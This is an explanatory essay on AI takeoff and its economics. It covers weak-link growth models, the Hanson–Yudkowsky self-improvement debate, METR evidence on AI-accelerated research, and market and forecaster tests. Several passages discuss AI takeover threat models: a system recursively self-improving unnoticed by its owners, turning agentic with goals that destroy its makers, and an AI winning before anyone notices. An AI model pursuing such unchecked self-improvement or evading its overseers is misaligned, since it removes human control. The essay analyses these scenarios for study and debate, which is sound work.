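Jones made the argument for a general audience in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026). A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than the computers people used in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. Still, he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

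The model behind this is in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Total output Y depends on the output of many tasks:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume σ is below 1. If σ is one half, the formula reduces to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …, so even if every task but one had infinite output, Y would only equal the output of the remaining task.

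In the same model, automation accounts for most past growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improve at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do, so economies grow by handing more tasks to machines. If American businesses had automated nothing more after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when each task was automated, a measurement they call "heroic".

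They then let automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. Their model therefore differs from other predictions of explosive growth mostly in its dates. Most people now alive would live to see an explosion in 2060.

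Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger who heard Jones speak, expects at least 30% growth by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger also questions the model's fixed list of tasks. Firms do often remove a weak link instead of speeding it up, as when streaming replaced video-shop clerks. Jones and Tonetti can count streaming as a new procedure for the old task of getting a film to a viewer, so the objection doesn't refute their model. But their historical data can't show how quickly AI will find such procedures.

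Software is the best place to look for weak links today because AI has advanced furthest there. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, including agents that work unattended, developers recorded 180% more batches of code changes but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. The estimated elasticity between AI output and human effort was 0.25, which implies that weak links strongly limit output. More new apps also appeared in several online stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

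This is good evidence against treating a gain in coding speed as a gain in output, but weaker evidence about the future. The effect on releases grew from 10% with autocomplete to 30% with agents. The study also measured quality only indirectly, so it may miss improvements within each release, and it leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson agrees with many rationalists that growth could become faster than anything on record. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he modeled two million years of estimated world output as a few long periods of steady growth. Output doubled about every 230,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial economy. The move to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the move to industry made it about 60 times faster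 again. Another speedup of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

Two transitions are very few to extrapolate from, and Hanson called the evidence weak, but he also proposed a mechanism for faster growth. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future in which engineers scan human brains and run them as software. Once factories can make workers as quickly as they make computers, labour stops being scarce and the economy doubles about every month, which is more than 4,000-fold growth in a year.

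Hanson rejects the idea that one system would capture this growth. Farming and industry both spread among many people, who traded with and copied one another, and he expects the next mode of growth to spread the same way.

### The foom debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over the speed of takeoff in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI in a single laboratory might go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours.

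Yudkowsky's central argument was about self-improvement. Natural selection produced human brains, and brains produced tools, but people could not use the tools to redesign their brains. An AI that rewrites its own code improves its ability to make further improvements. He compared this to Enrico Fermi's nuclear reactor of 1942. The reactor did little as workers piled up uranium, until each fission began to cause slightly more than one further fission on average and the reaction grew by itself.

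Hanson answered that people have always used tools to make better tools. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had his laboratory build computer tools partly to speed up its own work, but the laboratory did not pull ahead of the rest of the world. Self-improvement keeps accelerating only if each gain makes the next one easy enough, and people usually find the easiest gains first.

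Yudkowsky also argued from human evolution that a modest change in design can have enormous effects. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a similar layout, yet only humans went to the Moon. Hanson attributed this success to culture. He argued that humans could learn from one another and accumulate knowledge over thousands of generations, which made the whole species powerful rather than a single clever individual.

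This dispute stemmed from a disagreement about what intelligence consists of. If intelligence rests on a few deep insights, as Yudkowsky believed, one team might find the last of them and pull far ahead. Hanson thought it was mostly a vast stock of specific knowledge and small tools, which no team could build alone. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand.

Finally, Hanson argued that a leader's advantages spread to its rivals. Britain industrialised first, but other countries bought its machines, hired its engineers and copied its methods. Yudkowsky replied that an AI need not trade its discoveries, that parts of one AI might not work in another, and that rivals could not copy an innovation in time if the leading AI pulled ahead within days.

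Neither Yudkowsky's account nor Hanson's fits language models well. Fairly simple learning methods beat hand-entered knowledge, which favours Yudkowsky. But the methods needed enormous amounts of human text and expensive data centres, and several companies ended up with models of similar ability, which favours Hanson. This doesn't settle the argument about self-improvement, because until recently AI did little AI research.

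Hanson's argument about leakage also depends on speed. If AI research became ten times faster but copying did not, the nine-month lag that Cowen mentioned for open models would equal seven and a half years of progress at the old pace. The leader might then be much stronger than its rivals even though many companies were still competing.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would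 stop it. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Tom Davidson, who has written about explosive growth since 2021, divides the feedback loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse, because extra labour did help before a shortage of computing power limited progress. A shortage could still slow progress later, and Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

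The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. According to Smith's summary, they argue that AI progress has accelerated but each step has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Patel takes the opposite view and compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition to solving a famous open problem within a few years because they could practise on problems with checkable answers.

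METR's measurements support both views. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model succeeds at it in half of its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours. It doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. Models did worse on work that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful.

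Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compares such measurements with records of real work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the task lengths estimated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than those OpenAI recorded internally and 41 times longer than those Google recorded. If he is right, forecasts that extend the chart to year-long projects are premature. But a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would delay a given ability by around 18 months if performance on real work improved at the rate on METR's chart. Naam's data suggest that it improves more slowly, which would make the delay longer.

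The weak links in AI research also differ from those Demirer and colleagues found. An app needs customers, but an AI company can use a better training method as soon as it finds one. AI research might therefore accelerate for some time before GDP reflected it, and slow growth elsewhere in the economy would not prove takeoff was far away.

### Danger without an explosion

In his March 2023 post "AI Risk, Again", Hanson argued that the foom scenario requires one system to improve itself far more than its rivals, across a very wide range of abilities, without its owners noticing in time. The system must also turn from a tool into an agent with its own plans, and its goals must change so much that it would destroy the people who made it. He found this combination unlikely and expected companies to keep testing and correcting their products, as they do with other technologies. That expectation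 is less plausible if the economy doubles every month, because it would grow 64-fold during a six-month safety test.

Hanson does expect AI to have different values from ours eventually. He sees AIs as humanity's descendants and thinks descendants always drift from their ancestors' values. A medieval peasant would be appalled by much of modern life, and if human culture kept changing without AI, people in the distant future would probably appal us too. He thinks much of the fear of AI is really a fear of this kind of change. In later writing he has worried more about the drift of human culture itself.

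This explains why Hanson can sound calm about a future that many rationalists dread. To them, a handover to AIs with other values could count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Hanson would see it as closer to inheritance. But the comparison doesn't cover the case that worries Yudkowsky most, because parents whose children disagree with them usually die of old age, whereas Yudkowsky expects AI to kill people.

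Smith doubts that self-improvement is the right thing to argue about, but in November he found that nearly every discussion of AI safety he came across was about it. He fears designed pathogens, which would not require an intelligence explosion, so people could still be in danger even if the explosion is far off.

Jones's economics supports Smith here. An economy needs nearly all its links to improve before it grows much faster, but an attacker needs to break only one. Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. So weak links can delay the benefits of AI and bring the harms forward. Attackers have weak links too, since someone who designs a virus still has to make it, but a hacker needs little beyond a computer.

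## What financial markets and forecasters say

Investors stand to gain or lose money depending on how AI turns out, so share and bond prices may reflect what they expect. Cowen asks why people who predict disaster don't bet on it. Other economists have checked whether interest rates are as high as they would be if investors expected explosive growth or extinction.

### Cowen's challenge

Cowen thinks anyone who expects AI to end in disaster should be short the market, which means holding something that gains when share prices fall. He has listed ten replies he considers mistaken, including that nobody knows when the disaster will come and that money will be useless afterwards.

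He returned to the subject in August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, after the journalist Tom Chivers objected. Chivers's median expectation was that AI would boost the economy enormously, in which case a bet against shares would lose money. He also saw some risk that AI would kill everyone, in which case nobody could collect on the bet.

Cowen answered that a worried person can stay invested in shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on far out-of-the-money puts. A put is the right to sell shares at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the put costs little and pays only in a crash. He argued that many, perhaps almost all, of the bad scenarios include visible crises well before everyone dies, and that puts would pay out during those crises. If no crisis comes, the buyer has wasted some money on insurance. Cowen suspected that worried people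 don't buy puts because deep down they think AI "really won't be that bad after all."

The following month Yglesias replied that the investment advice he gets from safety advocates is mostly to buy. They told him to buy Nvidia, which paid off, and some of them recommend options that pay if the whole stock market soars. They expect a boom before any catastrophe, and the boom matters more to investors. For an investor, he wrote, the opposite of their position is that AI is a bubble. But he found it a little embarrassing for them that their trades so closely resemble an optimist's.

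Fear of AI can be a reason to buy AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents, models investors who worry that AI will take away their livelihoods and who buy AI shares because these would rise if that happened. The shares protect them against losing their income, but not against extinction.

Whether Cowen's puts are a good buy depends on their price. For example, a put that costs $1 and pays $20 if the market crashes within a year breaks even when the chance of a crash is 5%. Someone who sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe over the next 20 years, and thinks half of such catastrophes would start with a crash, would add about a quarter of a percentage point to that 5%. The put would then return $1.05 on average, which is hardly worth the trouble. For someone with the same view of crashes who sees a 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years, it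 would return about $1.67.

So the challenge is a strong argument against people who expect a gradual disaster soon, but a weak one against Yudkowsky, who thinks an AI may win before investors notice anything. Puts would also expire worthless if AI companies stayed hugely profitable until people lost control. Failing to buy them is weak evidence of insincerity. Leaving a job at a leading AI company, as Jacob Coxon did in September, is surely a more expensive way to show a belief.

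### The interest-rate test

Share prices are hard to interpret because an AI boom may raise them while extinction would make them worthless. Interest rates ought to rise if investors expect either outcome. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023 and expanded it that November in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and people who expect to be dead have none. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more to get a loan. In the simplest version, with no uncertainty about growth,

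real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth).

Chow and colleagues set impatience, or how much people prefer having things now to having them a year from now, at 1%. They set aversion to uneven consumption, or how much people dislike being poor in some years and rich in others, at 1, so each extra percentage point of growth adds a percentage point to the interest rate.

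| What investors expect | Sum | Real interest rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal growth of 2%, no extinction risk | 1 + 0 + 2 | 3% |
| Explosive growth of 30%, no extinction risk | 1 + 0 + 30 | 31% |
| Normal growth of 2%, 5% yearly extinction risk | 1 + 5 + 2 | 8% |

At the end of 2022, the US 30-year real interest rate was 1.6%, and real rates in the data had never gone above 5%.

Chow and colleagues also ran a version in which the arrival date of transformative AI was uncertain. They used a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which implied a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043, and assumed a 15% chance that such AI would kill everyone. The 30-year rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% in a world without transformative AI. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 percentage points.

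In the same model, raising the chance that AI kills everyone from zero to 100% increased the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The test therefore reflects when investors expect transformative AI, but barely distinguishes those who expect it to go very well from those who expect it to kill them. Low rates are thus evidence against Yudkowsky's view only if he expects extinction soon.

It is also weak against moderate fears. A one-in-three chance of extinction, spread evenly over 30 years, comes to about 1.3% a year, which would lift the rate in the table from 3% to 4.3%. The model without AI already missed the actual rate by 1.2 points, so an effect of that size would be hard to see. A 95% chance over the same period would be easy to see, because it would lift the rate to about 12.5%.

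### The evidence behind it

The link between growth and interest rates is an old idea, but economists had struggled to find it in the data. To estimate real interest rates, most had to guess what inflation people expected and subtract it from ordinary bond yields. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so they didn't have to guess. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next ten years. Chow and colleagues later reported a similar link using inflation forecasts for 89 countries.

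The ten-year periods overlap and the four economies move together, so there are fewer independent observations than there appear to be in the charts. Growth also never came near 30% in any of these countries.

There is almost no direct evidence on how people respond to the risk of extinction. The best substitute is evidence from people whose own life expectancy changed or who learned it was short. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened lives, people saved more and spent more on schooling. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people plan less for a future they don't expect to see. But bond investors may respond less strongly to AI risk, because most of them have only heard an argument for it, which is less conclusive than a genetic diagnosis.

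### Is AI far off, or are investors wrong?

Chow and colleagues offered two explanations for low interest rates. Either transformative AI is probably decades away, or investors have badly misjudged it and someone can profit from their mistake. They leaned towards trusting the market, pointing out that after the first hydrogen bomb tests, the economist Armen Alchian worked out from share prices alone that the secret ingredient was lithium.

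A person who thinks investors are wrong can bet against long-term government bonds, whose prices fall when rates rise. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky gave a general reason to doubt arguments based on market prices. Prices are reliable when people who spot a mistake can make money by correcting it. Nobody can easily bet against an overpriced house, for example, so houses can stay overpriced even if many people know it. Similarly, an investor who is certain of extinction profits from shorting bonds only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money.

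Chow and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that the bet fails only if takeoff is very sudden and investors stay oblivious until the end. They added that anyone who declines the bet should check that they believe both. They also suggested borrowing, which works even if extinction comes suddenly. If the interest rate is zero and you think there is a 50% chance of extinction next year, you can borrow $10 and expect to repay $5 on average.

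In 2023, Mowshowitz advised worried readers not to run up debts in the expectation of doom, because they might survive and still owe the money. This is sensible advice for a household, but it makes interest rates a less reliable test of whether people expect extinction. That fear raises rates only if the people who hold it save less or borrow more. If they plan mainly for the futures in which they survive, the only ones where planning helps, even a widespread fear of extinction might barely move rates.

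Rates have since gone up. In a 2026 Mercatus Center podcast interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75% in late March, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thought technology companies' borrowing for data centres was probably part of the reason, but attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to central banks fighting inflation. He said the test rules out investors confidently expecting growth of 10% or 30% soon, but expectations of 5% growth, which he said would be astounding, would be hard to detect.

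### Bond yields when new models come out

If investors learn about AI from new models, bond yields should move when companies release them. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers releases from ChatGPT in November 2022 to the end of 2025.

Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks after the release. The fall was statistically significant in a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release, even after a correction for testing many bonds at once, but not in a 30-day window. Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their date for general AI. The declines came mostly around the 17 releases where forecasters did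 so, and yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

Chow and colleagues would predict the opposite, since good news about AI should raise rates. If their formula is right, each release must have led investors to expect either slower growth or a lower risk of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that the average release would have had to cut expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points over all 30 releases. It is hard to believe that three years of AI progress led investors to expect much slower growth.

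Marginal Revolution reported on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, which covered only 2023 and 2024, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), and answered the title's question with "No". By July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi were drawing nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that because government bonds have no direct connection to AI, the movements in these bonds suggest that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, whatever they think it will do.

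Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, asked whether AI news could explain why the neutral rate is about one percentage point higher than in 2020. The neutral rate is the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Around AI releases, each of their four estimates of it fell, by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. So someone who bet on rising rates in early 2023 because of AI may well have made money, but rates apparently rose for other reasons.

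### How rates could fall although growth explodes

In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. The extra return that people demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%, and long-term bond yields fall slightly.

In Andrews and Farboodi's account, AI makes the owners of risky assets richer, but the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may own few risky assets and may also lose wages. They expect to be poorer even as the economy booms, so they save more, and interest rates fall. The formula misses this effect because it uses a single growth rate, which assumes that everyone's income rises together.

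Daniel Björkegren, building on the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their owners can run, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. This pattern is consistent with open models spreading the gains more widely, though other explanations are possible.

Uncertainty also complicates the link between growth and interest rates. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) inferred growth expectations from what five technology companies are spending, about $380 billion in 2025 and roughly double that in 2026. They concluded that the spending makes sense only if AI greatly raises productivity, and they put expected long-run growth at about 7% a year. By the simple formula, an increase in growth from 2% to 7% should add five percentage points to the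 interest rate. In their model it adds about half a point, because the growth is so uncertain that people want safe assets.

Decker raised a different problem in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*. If AI leads to wonderful new products, a dollar may buy more happiness in the future than it does now, which is a reason to save. Chow and colleagues had accepted that new goods could have this effect, but noted that it applies only to growth, because people who expect to die before they can use the new products have no reason to save for them.

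These results badly weaken the test as evidence about growth. Low rates might mean that investors expect little from AI, or that they expect large gains that most people won't share. The test is more reliable for extinction risk, which raised rates in every type of model that Chow and colleagues reviewed. But investors who feared both extinction and poverty might push rates up for one reason and down for the other, and an outsider would see only the net effect.

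Maresca's own results depend heavily on the details of the model. In his earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete to build up wealth because wealth will decide who controls AI labour, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. Cowen's "Third Law" is that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong, and it has held up quite well on this subject.

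### What forecasters expect

Researchers can also ask people what they expect instead of inferring it from prices. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

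The median member of each group expected American growth of about 2.5% a year up to 2030. That is above most official forecasts but roughly the rate at which the economy was already growing.

Karger and colleagues then described three levels of AI ability that the world might reach by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. It finishes years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and these were the median forecasts of yearly growth if it came true:

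| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% |

The abstract, which is the same in the National Bureau of Economic Research version, gives a growth forecast of "around 4%" for all the experts together. Economists alone forecast 3.5%. Even the AI experts' median is far below explosive growth, though some of them forecast more than 10%.

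Experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly over what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less over how soon it would arrive. Many of these economists expected growth like that of the decades after the Second World War, even when they imagined AI that beats people at nearly everything. To explain their forecasts, participants cited slow adoption, an ageing population and infrastructure bottlenecks. These findings count against the view, common among rationalists, that economists are calm only because they haven't noticed how fast AI is improving.

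These forecasts have several limitations. The survey showed participants past growth figures before they answered, which may have anchored them close to 2.5%. It also reminded them that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay the use of AI, so some may have forecast a world where very capable AI goes mostly unused. The scenarios stop in 2030, so each participant had to imagine what AI would be like over the following two decades. Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey. The median forecasts also don't show how likely participants thought extreme outcomes were. The typical economist gave a 10% chance that growth in the rapid scenario would exceed 7% in the late 2040s.

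The scenarios are also becoming outdated quickly. In the slow scenario for 2030, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. Real freelance work is messier than METR's tests, but the 27-hour time horizon suggests that AI in 2026 is already close to the slow scenario, at least in programming.

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd is more bullish than most, but he also underestimated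 AI. He had predicted that it would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but by September it had reached 94%.

Anyone who takes Todd's results seriously should give the rapid scenario a higher probability than the economists' 14%. But even if the economists were certain of it, their median forecast for the late 2040s would rise only from 2.5% to 3.5%. This is because their doubts are mainly about the economy outside AI, whereas Todd scored predictions about AI and its sales. Revenue of $100 billion is remarkable for two young companies, but it equals about 0.3% of American GDP.
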